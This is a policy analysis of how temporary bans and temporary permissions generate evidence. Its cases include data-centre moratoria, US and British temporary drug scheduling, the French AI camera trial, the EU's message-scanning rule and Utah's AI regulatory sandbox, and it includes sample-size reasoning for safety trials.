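Maine's legislature wrote a better schedule than either of New York's, but it never took effect. Its bill, LD 307, would have set up a 13-member council to study where data centres should go and how to protect electricity customers and the environment. The council's report would have been due on 1 February 2027, nine months before the bill's ban on permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more ended on 1 November 2027.

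Those nine months suited Maine's legislative calendar. In odd-numbered years the legislature normally sits until mid-June, and most laws take effect 90 days after it adjourns. Members could have read the report in February, passed a law by June and had it in force by mid-September, six weeks before the ban ended. But a report two months late would have left about ten weeks for hearings and votes, and one five months late would have missed the session.

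The start was the riskier part, because the council would have had a little over nine months from the governor's decision on the bill to find its members, hold meetings, get data and write. A council that mainly gathered what was already known could have done this, since it would not have had to follow the formal steps of an environmental impact statement, but it would not have had time to measure much.

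Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April 2026 because it lacked an exemption she wanted, not because of its timetable. She wrote in her veto letter that a moratorium was appropriate and that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data centre on the site of a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The developers expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones.

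Mills still wanted the study. In *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, her office promised an executive order creating a council to do the work the bill had called for, "without delay", but gave no date for the order and no deadline for a report. The promise has some value because the council could have collected the same data without a ban. But the bill's dates no longer applied, so legislators would not have to vote by November 2027 if they wanted to keep the restriction.

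### Who gains when the study is late

Whether delay helps the supporters or the opponents of a technology depends on what the law allows in the meantime:

| What happens if the study is late | Who gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A ban ends anyway | People who want the activity | New York's mining permits |
| A ban continues until the study is done | People who want the ban | New York's fracking pause |
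| A permission ends anyway | People who want the activity stopped | Surveillance powers with an expiry date |
| A permission continues until officials decide | People already using it | Greenidge's old air permit |

The last of these can be very valuable. Greenidge's permit was due to expire in September 2021, but the company had applied to renew it and kept mining for more than four years while it fought the refusal.

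The District of Columbia's restriction on driverless cars has no end date. Companies can test the cars there with a person on board, but the city would have to change its rules to allow a taxi service without one. By early 2026 the driverless car company Waymo wanted to start such a service, but Charles Allen, who chaired the council's transport committee, was waiting for an overdue study from the city's transport department. Allen may have had other reasons for caution, but the missing study was reason enough not to act, and the delay kept the taxis off the streets.

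None of this shows that anyone delays a study on purpose. There is no evidence that New York's officials did so with the mining study, and their agency is also two years late with its climate rules, so it may just be slow. Incentives can still affect a study because they determine who is willing to help with it. Bitcoin miners knew that their ban would end on a fixed date whatever the department found, so they had nothing to gain by volunteering figures on their electricity use. When applications are on hold until a study is finished, developers have a strong reason to answer questions quickly, and their opponents have a reason to slow the study down, for example by asking for more research or challenging the statement in court.

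The executive branch often controls a study's pace and may have its own preferences. Hochul's appointees ran the agency that was late with the mining study, and they run the one now studying data centres. A governor who doesn't want to choose between the technology industry and people worried about their electricity bills can let an open-ended study run on. Legislators can find this convenient too, since a study in progress is a respectable reason to put off a difficult vote. An executive order adds more uncertainty because the governor can withdraw it at any time, with or without a study.

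This is why it matters whether the New York pause really ends after a year. If it does, a developer who expects unfavourable findings has reason to say as little as possible until 14 July 2027 and then apply for a permit. If the pause lasts until the statement is finished, the same developer would want it finished soon, even if the findings are unfavourable.

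## What can be learned while a technology is banned: lessons from drug law

A study can be finished on time and still find little, because the law has stopped the activity the researchers wanted to observe. Most evidence about a product's harms and benefits comes from ordinary use, so the better a ban works, the less of that evidence there is. If people ignore the ban, researchers can observe more, but people who keep using a banned product are unlikely to be typical of the public.

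Governments often ban new drugs before anyone has studied them properly, and many of those bans start out temporary.

### What evidence is left

| Source | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Whether a product can cause a particular harm, and how | How often the harm happens in ordinary use |
| People who used it before the ban | Common effects over months or years | Effects on typical users, since early users chose the product themselves |
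| Places where it is still legal | How often harms and benefits occur in a real market | Whether the same would happen under local conditions |
| Trials that the law exempts | Whether the product caused an effect, if researchers assign it at random | Rare harms, and effects that take longer than the trial |

Laboratory work is usually the quickest research to do while a drug is banned. Before Britain temporarily banned methoxetamine in 2012, sellers promoted it as a ketamine substitute that was easier on the bladder. Researchers gave it to mice for three months and found damage to their bladders and kidneys. This was a good reason to doubt the sellers' claim, but it couldn't show how many human users would fall ill.

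Evidence from other countries can mislead. In May 2019 China banned the chemical relatives of fentanyl, a powerful synthetic painkiller, as a class. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that American border officers seized fentanyl and its relatives arriving from China 352 times in fiscal year 2018, and only 10 times in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020. But the decline had begun before the ban took effect, and seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669 over the same period.

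Trials exempted from a ban give the clearest evidence about cause and effect, if the law allows them and somebody pays for them. Switzerland banned the commercial growing of genetically modified crops but allowed and funded research on them.

### Banning thousands of drugs at once

Doctors prescribe fentanyl for severe pain, and traffickers also sell it. Chemists can alter the molecule in many ways, so each time the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) banned one version, traffickers could switch to another. On 6 February 2018, the DEA banned as a class all substances that differed from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change, except those the law already controlled by name. The class includes thousands of substances, many of which may never have been made.

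The order put them all in Schedule I, the strictest category in US drug law, for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025) explains how such emergency orders work. The DEA can ban a substance for two years, and for a third if it has started the process for a permanent ban. It has to consider only three factors: the pattern of abuse, how widespread the abuse is, and the risk to public health. A permanent ban requires eight, including what the drug does in the body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates these, and if it recommends against a ban, the DEA can't impose one. The temporary ban gives the FDA time for this evaluation.

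This can work for a single drug, but it failed for the whole class. By December 2021 the FDA (2021) had concluded that it could not make the required finding for the class. It had data on the harms and effects of fewer than 30 of the substances, and some that scientists had tested lacked the opioid activity that was supposed to make the class dangerous. Without that finding, only Congress could make the ban permanent.

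Congress had already extended the ban. Its *Temporary Reauthorization and Study of the Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl Analogues Act* (2020) became law on the day the DEA's order was due to expire. It moved the ban's expiry to 6 May 2021 and required GAO to report within a year. Its study clause was better than most because it named an independent body, gave it a right to federal agencies' records, set out detailed questions, and left three months between the report and the expiry date. GAO published its report on 12 April 2021, two months late and 24 days before the ban was due to end.

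### What the auditors could conclude

| Congress asked about | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| Harmless or useful drugs caught by the ban | Government scientists had evaluated 15 substances, all dangerous |
| Overdose deaths | No national count existed for these substances |
| Police and border encounters | Laboratory reports fell from 7,058 in 2016–17 to 787 in 2018–19 |
| Prosecutions | Eight cases had used the class ban |
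| Research | The DEA had approved all 28 applicants, but researchers complained of delays |

The 89% fall in laboratory reports is misleading as evidence for the ban, and GAO did not determine what caused it. Shortly before the class ban, the DEA had banned 11 of these drugs by name, which moved them out of the category GAO was counting. Laboratories reported those 11 drugs 5,065 times in 2018–19. Adding them back gives 5,852 reports, a fall of roughly 17%.

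The DEA had a better argument. It had identified 26 new versions of fentanyl in the 25 months before the ban and only 12 in the 30 months after it. This comparison is more relevant because the agency wanted to discourage new versions. But it can't separate the effect of the American ban from the effects of the Chinese ban or of traffickers' decisions to sell ordinary fentanyl instead.

The 15 evaluations are also hard to interpret because the DEA had picked those substances from ones that turned up in forensic laboratories, so traffickers had already selected them for their effects. But of the 31 relatives of fentanyl that the DEA had listed by name by 2021, and that would otherwise have fallen within the class, five (16%) had accepted medical uses. One was remifentanil, which doctors use for pain relief during surgery. That sample isn't random either, since drug companies had presumably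 developed some of these drugs as medicines. Nobody knows what share of the thousands of untested substances would be dangerous, useful or inert.

Congress wasn't ready to decide, so the *Extending Temporary Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl Analogues Act* (2021), signed two days before the ban was due to end, extended it until October. By March 2025, Congress had extended the ban ten times, nine of them after GAO's report.

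Those four years would have been enough to fix the data. But in June 2025, seven years after the class ban began, the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* noted that the DEA and federal prosecutors still did not generally separate cases under the ban from other cases involving relatives of fentanyl. It suggested that Congress consider requiring them to do so.

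### How the research exemption worked

American scientists can get approval to make, hold and study Schedule I drugs, which are usually described as illegal. They need permission from their state and their institution, then a registration from the DEA. The FDA judges the proposal's scientific merit, and the DEA checks the researcher's background and inspects the laboratory's security.

GAO found that the federal part of registration took a median of 56 days once an application was complete, though one researcher waited 216. The whole process could take more than a year. One scientist at a small institution told GAO that he had no registration because his employer lacked the staff to manage the process. Research organisations said that students and junior scientists chose other research topics to avoid it.

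By contrast, a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) fact sheet counted 36 registered researchers in November 2024 and concluded that the ban had "minimal effect on research". The agency's count was 38 by July 2025. Neither number supports that conclusion without an estimate of how many people would have studied these substances if there had been no ban. An approval rate of 100% has the same flaw, because it leaves out everyone who never applied.

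Of the 27 registrations active in 2020, 13 were for detecting the drugs and six were for pharmacology under DEA contracts. The remaining eight were for other research on what the thousands of substances in the class do in the body. Some of the researchers GAO interviewed described a catch-22, in which the law treats a drug as having no medical value and so makes it harder to find out whether it has any.

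### The permanent ban

U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made the class ban permanent on 16 July 2025. It also made research on all Schedule I drugs easier, at least on paper:

- A scientist who already has a registration for Schedule I or II can start a new project 30 days after notifying the government. This applies only to projects that certain federal departments run or fund, or that study a drug under an FDA investigational exemption.
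- The government must respond within 45 days to an eligible scientist who has no registration.
- Colleagues can work under one person's registration, and one registration can cover several sites in the same city or county.
- A registered Schedule I researcher who is already studying a drug when the government bans it can carry on, if they apply for permission within 90 days.

Several of these provisions match recommendations that a group of federal agencies sent to Congress in 2019. But that group also wanted a quick way to remove substances that turned out to be harmless, and Congress had asked GAO in the 2020 law to recommend one. Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) confirms that the act has no such procedure. A scientist who finds a harmless member of the class will have to wait for the ordinary process or another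 act of Congress.

Opponents had a reasonable case for one. Human Rights Watch (2023), in a joint letter with more than 150 groups, argued that some members of the class were inert and that at least one might act like naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Human Rights Watch (2023) also wrote a letter supporting a rival bill, the TEST Act, which would have banned new members of the class for up to four years while the government evaluated each one and published the findings.

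The health department's scientists could probably have kept up with evaluating the drugs people were actually selling, though not the thousands that exist only as possible formulas. They had evaluated 15 substances in about two years, while the DEA was finding about five new ones a year.

The Justice Department had six months to issue rules for the research provisions, and it missed the deadline of 16 January 2026. Three senators who had backed the law wrote to ask when the department would comply (Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, *Heinrich, Cassidy, King Press DOJ on Status of Bipartisan HALT Fentanyl Act*). Students for Sensible Drug Policy's *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026) reports that some of the group's members had tried to use the new notification process and got no help. The group is not neutral, since it opposed the permanent ban, but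 the senators made much the same complaint. The Drug Enforcement Administration (2026) lists its official notices from July to early December 2026, and none of them carries out the research provisions.

The act applies whether or not the rules are finished, so scientists may already have these rights. But few universities will let their staff handle Schedule I drugs before the rules are finished. The act also required the Justice Department's inspector general to report on research with fentanyl by July 2026. No vote depends on the findings, because the ban no longer expires.

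The same issue arose again in July 2026, when Students for Sensible Drug Policy (2026) and other petitioners asked the DEA to wait 180 days before temporarily banning SR-17018, an experimental opioid, so that researchers and federal agencies could gather evidence on that specific compound. The DEA issued the ban on 27 August, less than two months after giving notice.

### When temporary bans become permanent

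Britain's temporary bans are shorter, lasting up to twelve months. Under a 2011 law, the Home Secretary can impose one on a new drug after consulting the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a panel of outside experts. The ban makes it a crime to produce, import or sell the drug, but not to possess it for personal use. Meanwhile, the council reviews the evidence and advises on whether to make the ban permanent.

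This worked as planned with methoxetamine. The order began in April 2012, the council reported in October, and a permanent ban took effect in February 2013, about five weeks before the order would have expired. But the government issued second orders for methiopropamine, a stimulant, and for several drugs related to the medicine Ritalin while the council gathered more evidence, so those temporary bans lasted about two years.

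| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | 12 months, though ministers can issue a new order | Two years, plus one |
| Expert advice | Before the order and again while it runs | Mainly while it runs |
| Possession for personal use | Legal | A crime |

All five groups of drugs that Britain temporarily banned between 2012 and 2015 were later banned permanently. Temporary bans in America often become permanent too. The Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) *Schedules of Controlled Substances* made permanent a temporary ban on five sedatives from July 2023. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO) names three temporarily banned drugs that the DEA released after further evaluation, two relatives of fentanyl banned in 1985 and TFMPP, banned in 2002. GAO doesn't give the total number of temporary bans, so the share that became permanent is unknown.

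Britain's record of five confirmed bans out of five is only weak evidence that its reviewers approve bans automatically. Officials choose drugs for emergency bans that have already turned up in hospitals, police seizures or post-mortems. If 90% of those drugs are dangerous, a fair reviewer would confirm five bans in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵), compared with 100% for a reviewer who approved every ban.

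A reviewer's finding that a banned drug has no accepted medical use is weak evidence that the ban was right, because the ban may have discouraged anyone from looking for one. It is more informative to see whether the reviewer can decline to recommend a ban, and what happens when it does. The TFMPP case is reassuring because the health department did not recommend a ban and the DEA stopped controlling the drug.

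The fentanyl class gives more reason for suspicion, because Congress made the ban permanent even though the FDA said it could not make the finding. Congress may still have made the right choice. Two milligrams of fentanyl can kill, and legislators who think most of the class is similar could reasonably accept banning a few useful drugs by mistake. But they relied on that prior belief much more than on the study they had ordered.

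### How many users a study needs

Suppose researchers get an exemption to study a banned product, and none of the 500 users they follow is harmed. The product could still be unsafe, because the harm might be too rare to appear among 500 people.

When none of the n users in a study suffers a harm, the result puts an upper bound on how common that harm is. If the harm affects a fraction p of users, the chance that all n escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would make a harm-free result even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

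For 500 users, that is 0.6%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 users and no cases. The table applies this to chatbot toys, supposing that a million children would eventually own one:

| Children in the study, none harmed | Upper bound on the rate | Children who could still be harmed, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
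| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a study of 500 children would find no cases about 95% of the time. Legislators would therefore learn almost nothing about a harm that rare from a study that found no cases.

The formula assumes that the children in the study resemble future owners, that researchers would notice every case, and that harm appears before the study ends. The first assumption, that the sample is representative, failed in the fentanyl evaluations because traffickers had in effect chosen the 15 substances. A random sample of 15 with the same result would still have left room for up to about 20% of the class to be harmless, and this sample could not support even that bound.

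Many of the harms people worry about with toys, such as poor sleep or slow language development, also occur in children who have no chatbot, so researchers would need a comparison group and often a much larger study. If 5% of children have some problem anyway and the toy raises that to 6%, a study would need about 8,100 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Larger effects are much easier to find. If the toy doubled the rate of a problem from 10% to 20%, 200 children in each group would be enough.

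A trial of chatbot toys with a few hundred families would be well worth running. It could show whether the toys often upset children, disrupt their sleep or reduce the time they spend with other people, and whether they have any benefits. The fairest design would give the toy to a randomly chosen half of the families at once and to the rest a year later. California's ban on chatbot toys lasts until 2031 and has no research exemption, so researchers would be wise to run the trial in another state.

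### Testing toys without selling them

Testers can learn a lot about a chatbot toy without involving any children. They can find out whether it gives dangerous instructions, whether its filters weaken during a long conversation, how well it handles a young child's speech, and where it sends recordings. They can also use software to simulate the child, which makes it practical to run a very large number of test conversations.

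The 3/n rule applies to conversations too. If 30,000 test conversations produce no dangerous answer, the upper bound on the rate is 1 in 10,000 conversations. A child who has three conversations a day will have about 1,000 in a year, so at that rate the chance of at least one dangerous answer in a year is nearly 10%. To lower the bound for each child to about 1% a year, testers would need some 300,000 conversations without a dangerous answer. Testers could probably run that many with software, but the result would hold only if the simulated conversations resembled real ones and the manufacturer didn't change the chatbot afterwards.

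Laboratory tests can show that a toy is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe. One conversation about where to find knives proves that the toy can have one, while thousands of harmless conversations only lower the upper bound on how often it does. The tests also provide little evidence about benefits, such as whether a lonely child is happier with the toy. If legislators have only this kind of evidence when a ban comes up for renewal, it will tend to favour keeping the ban, even if the toys would do more good than harm.

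Sales in other states can fill part of the gap. It would be better to follow children who own chatbot toys and similar children who don't than to compare California with its neighbours as a whole. If 5% of children elsewhere own a chatbot toy and it causes a problem in a tenth of them, the two populations will differ by only half a percentage point, which ordinary differences between states could easily hide.

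Studies like these could reach a few thousand children, enough to rule out harms that affect more than about one child in a thousand. Ruling out rarer harms would take larger trials, and no trial under a ban is likely to enrol 30,000 children. Legislators would instead have to rely on places that allow sales, or allow some sales themselves and require someone to count the harms.

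## What temporary permissions can show: AI trials with an expiry date

A temporary permission lets people use a technology while someone records the results. A busy camera network or a popular chatbot can produce 30,000 cases in a day, more than any trial under a ban is likely to produce. Those cases show what happened while people used the technology, but to work out its effect, an evaluator also needs to know what would have happened without it.

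### What an evaluator needs

Suppose a railway adds software to its cameras in ten stations to spot people walking onto the tracks, and guards there stop 40 people that year. The figure means little without a baseline. If guards at those stations stopped 25 people the year before, the software might account for the extra 15, but so might the hiring of more guards or a rise in trespassing.

A comparison group helps with that. If the number rose from 25 to 35 at ten similar stations without the software, only about five of the 15 could be due to the software, and a difference that small could be luck. The comparison is fairest if a lottery decides which stations get the software, because managers tend to put new equipment where they expect it to be useful.

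The evaluator also needs a log of errors. A false alarm leaves a record, but a missed event leaves one only if somebody notices it some other way. Engineers measure precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of real events that set off an alert. If 400 people walk onto the tracks and the software sends 100 alerts, 80 of them correct, precision is 80% and recall is 20%. An operator can raise precision by setting the software to ignore doubtful cases, but the software will then miss more people.

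Finally, somebody has to choose the outcome the trial will be judged on before the results come in. A trial with eight kinds of event and four operators has 32 results to choose from. If the software had no effect and the results were independent, there would still be about an 81% chance that at least one of them passed the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

### France's camera trial

A French law of 19 May 2023, passed to prepare for the Paris Olympics, allowed software to analyse live security camera footage on a trial basis until 31 March 2025. Four organisations took part. The software alerted a human operator when it detected any of eight kinds of situation, such as an abandoned bag or a person in a closed area. The law ruled out facial recognition and allowed the software to be used only to protect sports, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or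 serious harm, including on the public transport that served them.

The Paris police, the Paris metro operator RATP, the national railway SNCF and the city of Cannes took part. The law required an evaluation three months before the trial ended, and a decree assigned it to a committee with an independent chair. Thirteen of its members were outsiders, including four members of parliament, experts on data protection and civil liberties, and the mayor of a town that had not taken part. Others represented the services that used or oversaw the software.

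Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) reports the results by type of event. The figures below come from RATP during the Olympics, the police during the Paralympics, and SNCF over 56 days at six events:

| Event | False alarms, as a share of alerts | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a closed area | RATP 21%, SNCF 26% | Generally satisfactory |
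| Movement in the wrong direction | Police 0 of 21 | Generally satisfactory |
| Overcrowding | RATP 12%, police 10% | Generally satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movement | Police 0 of 2 | Too few cases to judge |
| Abandoned object | RATP 78%, SNCF 67% | Very uneven |
| Firearm | No rate given; only Cannes tested it | Poor at first, then better |
| Fire | Police 3 of 7 | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | No rate given | Very unsatisfactory |

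The software flagged car lights and illuminated signs as fires, and in one case a pavement as a fallen person. At the Cannes film festival it raised 37,194 alarms, none of which required sending an officer.

Even correct alerts were rarely useful. RATP counted 2,085 alerts during the Olympics, of which 1,569 were correct and 14 mattered to its security staff. SNCF's software correctly spotted 102 unattended objects during the Games, but 81 of them were cleaning equipment.

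The police figures show why an evaluator should define the outcome first. The police said 55 of their 431 detections during the Paralympics were useful and led the control room to act. The committee looked for interventions in risky situations that nobody would have detected without the software, and found one by the police in the whole trial. Both counts may be accurate, but they would give a legislator very different impressions.

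### What the French trial could not measure

Nobody knows how many events the software missed. SNCF had planned to measure recall, but the Sénat, France's upper house, found that it never did, because it would have needed to stage incidents or check the software against real ones. The committee had wanted staff to leave a bag on a platform or walk into a closed area and see whether the software noticed. It seems this would have cost little compared with the trial. At one Olympic site, the software spotted two police patrols in a closed area. At the committee's request, the police checked whether it had missed any other patrols, and it hadn't.

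The missing figure matters because some operators had set the software to raise few alerts. RATP set the speed threshold for a sudden crowd movement so high that the software recorded none during the Olympics. We can learn almost nothing about the software from a false alarm rate of zero under that setting.

The trial had no proper comparison group. SNCF used the software in stations where staff couldn't cover every area, and left out the stations near the Stade de France because they were full of police. That was a sensible way to use it, but a difference between stations with and without the software could reflect their staffing. RATP halved its response time to alerts, but it had also brought in extra staff for the Games.

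The Olympics were an odd place to test software as a substitute for human attention, because about 30,000 police and gendarmes were on duty in the Paris region on an average day, according to the Sénat. The software was allowed because of the Games, but the committee found it less useful there than at ordinary concerts and matches.

Timing caused other problems. Operators started testing in March 2024, but the committee did not settle its evaluation protocol until 25 July, the day before the opening ceremony. By then the interior ministry had chosen the suppliers. Three of the four operators tested the same product, made by Wintics, and the fourth, Cannes, tested one from Videtics. Because the law tied the software to particular events, most deployments lasted only a day or two, which left little time to adjust it. At a marathon in Cannes, the software had the direction of travel reversed,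 and the supplier didn't fix the error until after the race.

The committee concluded that the trial could not support any general judgement on AI in video surveillance. It found no breach of civil liberties and declined to say whether the trial should continue. The trial's design was already weak before most of the committee's members were appointed. A lack of independence doesn't seem to have been the problem, since the committee had good access and published unflattering figures.

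### From March 2025 to December 2030

The government tried to extend the trial before it ended, but the permission lapsed and then came back:

| Date | What happened | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | The Olympics law authorises the trial | 31 March 2025 |
| 24 April 2025 | The Constitutional Council strikes down an extension | Already passed |
| 20 March 2026 | A law for the 2030 Winter Olympics restarts the trial | 31 December 2027 |
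| 14 August 2026 | The Council upholds most of a security law, known as RIPOST, that extends it again | 31 December 2030 |

Parliament had put the first extension in a bill on transport security. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group, notes in a court filing that the Council found no link, even an indirect one, between the extension and the original bill. The Council objected to the procedure, not to the cameras. Papers from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, give the dates of the original trial and of its revival, which would have ended two years before the Winter Olympics that justified it. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported the August decision.

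The latest extension also widens the trial. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that authorities can now use the software around buildings and public places at particular risk, as well as at events. A permit can last three months, and authorities can renew it for as long as the threat continues. In the amendment that restored the extension, the government told the Assemblée nationale that the purposes of the trial remained strictly the same.

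Three months at a fixed site could make a better study possible, because that is long enough to adjust the software properly, stage some incidents and compare the site with a similar one. But in September 2026 La Quadrature du Net was still asking whether the evaluation committee would be reappointed.

### Europe's message-scanning rule

Each French operator devised its own measures of success, which made the results hard to combine. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how learning is supposed to work under the EU's AI Act, which requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes. One company's experience is too little evidence to change the law, so intermediate bodies have to gather results from many companies and pass them to the European Commission. The EU had already tried to collect comparable data from companies under a different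 temporary rule, and had trouble adding it up.

In December 2020, a change in telecoms law extended the EU's confidentiality rules to webmail and messaging apps. This made it unclear whether companies could legally scan messages for child sexual abuse material, as some had been doing. A temporary rule that applied from August 2021 allowed them to scan until 3 August 2024 but did not require it. In return, each company had to report every year on the data it processed, the cases it found and its error rates. Member states had to supply figures on the children identified and the offenders convicted.

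That is a good list of outcomes, and the EU wrote it in advance, but the rule did not set a common format for reporting them. When the Commission reported in December 2023, more than four months late, it could not properly compare the companies' figures, and member states' figures were incomplete. Legislators mainly needed to know whether the benefit to children justified the intrusion on everyone else's privacy. The Commission saw no sign that the scanning was disproportionate, but said the data were insufficient for a definitive conclusion.

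The Commission had proposed an extension about three weeks before it published that report. In April 2024, legislators agreed to extend the rule to 3 April 2026 and told the Commission to create a standard reporting form. The Commission adopted the form that November, more than three years after the permission began.

Some of the most informative data came from a period when there was no permission. Between December 2020 and the start of the temporary rule, Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, while Google and Microsoft kept scanning. The US centre that receives companies' reports of child abuse material counted 58% fewer reports from the EU in the first 18 weeks. A fall that large and sudden is good evidence that scanning produced a lot of reports, but it doesn't show how many of them helped the police find a child.

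In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the rule by two years, to April 2028. The European Parliament and the member states failed to agree in March 2026, and the rule lapsed on 3 April. Companies could then regain the permission only through new legislation. The lapse could have provided a second natural experiment, better than the first because the standard form gave evaluators more consistent figures for the period before the lapse.

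### Utah's learning laboratory

Utah's law makes learning a more explicit goal than French or EU law does. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), which contains the state's AI Policy Act, created an Office of AI Policy to run a "learning laboratory". The office chooses topics to study and can sign agreements that relax state rules for one company for up to 12 months. Each agreement must limit how the company uses its product and specify safeguards. The office must report its findings and recommend laws to legislators by the end of each November.

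The act took effect on 1 May 2024, and the chapter that set up the office and laboratory was due to expire on 1 May 2025. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI was in another chapter, which did not have that expiry date. If legislators had done nothing, Utah would have lost the body meant to study the rule while the rule stayed in force.

A year was too short for the laboratory to finish a full-length trial. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* (2025) reports that the office announced its first agreement in late 2024, with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental wellness app for schools to offer to teenagers. The company had to refer severe cases to trusted adults. If the app strayed into therapy, which requires a licence in Utah, the company had 30 days to fix the problem.

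In March 2025, legislators extended the act to 1 July 2027 (text in AGORA's *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)* (2025)). They also passed a law that bars mental health chatbot companies from selling users' identifiable health information and requires the chatbots to disclose that they are not human. A company that files a detailed safety policy with the state gains some legal protection if its chatbot is accused of practising therapy without a licence. The policy must aim for a chatbot that poses no greater risk than a licensed therapist would.

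Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* says that both the ElizaChat agreement and the office's discussions with companies and health providers helped shape that law. That influence came quickly, but the agreement was too new to have produced much evidence of what the app did for teenagers. The office could learn which rules worried companies and what safeguards they would accept, which is useful for drafting a law, but it could not yet learn whether those safeguards worked.

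The chatbot law sets a standard that a trial could test. To find out whether a chatbot is riskier than a therapist, researchers need to know how often patients of licensed therapists come to harm, then follow similar people who use the chatbot and compare the rates. A company's safety policy can't supply either rate.

### The 2026 changes

Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May 2026, changed what the laboratory is likely to learn:

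| | 2024 act | 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of an agreement | 12 months, plus one extension of 12 months | 12 months, plus two extensions of 12 months |
| Audits | Optional cybersecurity audits for riskier products | Regular audits of every participant |
| Harmful incidents | Companies must report them immediately | No general duty; an agreement can require it |
| Benchmarks | The office must set them with participants and assess outcomes | No such duty |
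| Aim | Encourage development of AI | Encourage responsible deployment of AI |

The office can also now sign agreements that clarify how an existing law applies to a product, without relaxing it.

Regular audits are a clear improvement, because the office no longer has to rely on what companies choose to tell it. Three years is also long enough to see effects that take time to appear. But legislators dropped the two duties that most resemble an evaluation design, incident reports (a log of errors) and benchmarks (outcomes named in advance). The office can still put both into each agreement, and it may well do so. If it writes them differently each time, it will have the same problem as the Commission, whose figures can't be compared.

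Utah's legislature normally meets from January to early March, so the 2027 session is its last regular chance to renew the act before July. The report due at the end of November 2026 was the last one required before that session.

### One hundred patients, then five hundred

One of Utah's newest trials began on 5 October 2026, when a company called Nolla Health started a state-approved pilot in which its AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the conditions that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

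Loosening the review in stages makes sense, because a gross fault should show up early, while a physician can still stop the prescription. Rarer faults are another matter. This table assumes that the physician recognises every error:

| How often the AI makes a given error | Chance of seeing it in 100 patients | Chance of seeing it in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
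| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

So the first stage would probably catch an error that affects one patient in 20, and the second stage would probably catch one that affects one in 100. By the 3/n rule, 500 patients without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 0.6%. That is probably tolerable for acne creams, but the same result would be much less reassuring for a drug that can kill someone who takes it with the wrong medicine.

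A review of prescriptions also can't show how patients did after treatment. A physician can see that the AI chose an unsuitable cream, but not that a suitable one later caused a rash or didn't work. Acne treatments often take two or three months to show a benefit, so somebody would have to contact the patients again.

The physician's judgement is also an imperfect standard, because physicians disagree with one another and may be inclined to accept the AI's choice once they have seen it. A fairer test would have physicians prescribe for some of the same patients without seeing the AI's choice.

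Utah would need a comparison group to find out whether the AI is worse than physicians. If physicians make an unsuitable choice for 5% of patients and the AI does so for 10%, about 430 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The pilot's 500 would be enough if compared with a similar number of physicians' patients. If the rates were 1% and 2%, each group would need about 2,300 patients.

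After the 500th patient, detection depends on the size of the weekly sample. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week, an error that affected 1% of patients would turn up roughly one week in five or six. That would be slow if a software update had introduced a new fault. Results from the first 500 patients are also weak evidence about a version of the software that none of them used.

The thresholds are based on the number of patients, but the results should matter more. If the physician had to correct ten of the first 100 prescriptions, reaching the hundredth patient would be a poor reason to relax the review. Whoever runs a trial like this needs to decide beforehand how many corrections are too many.

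### Does a trial entrench the technology?

Opponents of the French trial object to its wider effects as well as its design. La Quadrature du Net calls it a "strategy of small steps", arguing that each extension makes the cameras more familiar and prevents a real debate about whether to have them. CNCDH (2024), France's national human rights commission, described the trial as a new stage in building a vast system for watching public space. France's privacy regulator had warned in 2019 that experiments should not have the aim or effect of getting people used to intrusive surveillance.

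The history partly supports this objection. France first authorised the trial for less than two years, for one set of events. It now runs to the end of 2030 and also covers buildings and public places at particular risk, even when no event is taking place there. The Assemblée nationale has also passed a bill for a similar trial to prevent theft in shops, but it had not become law by September 2026.

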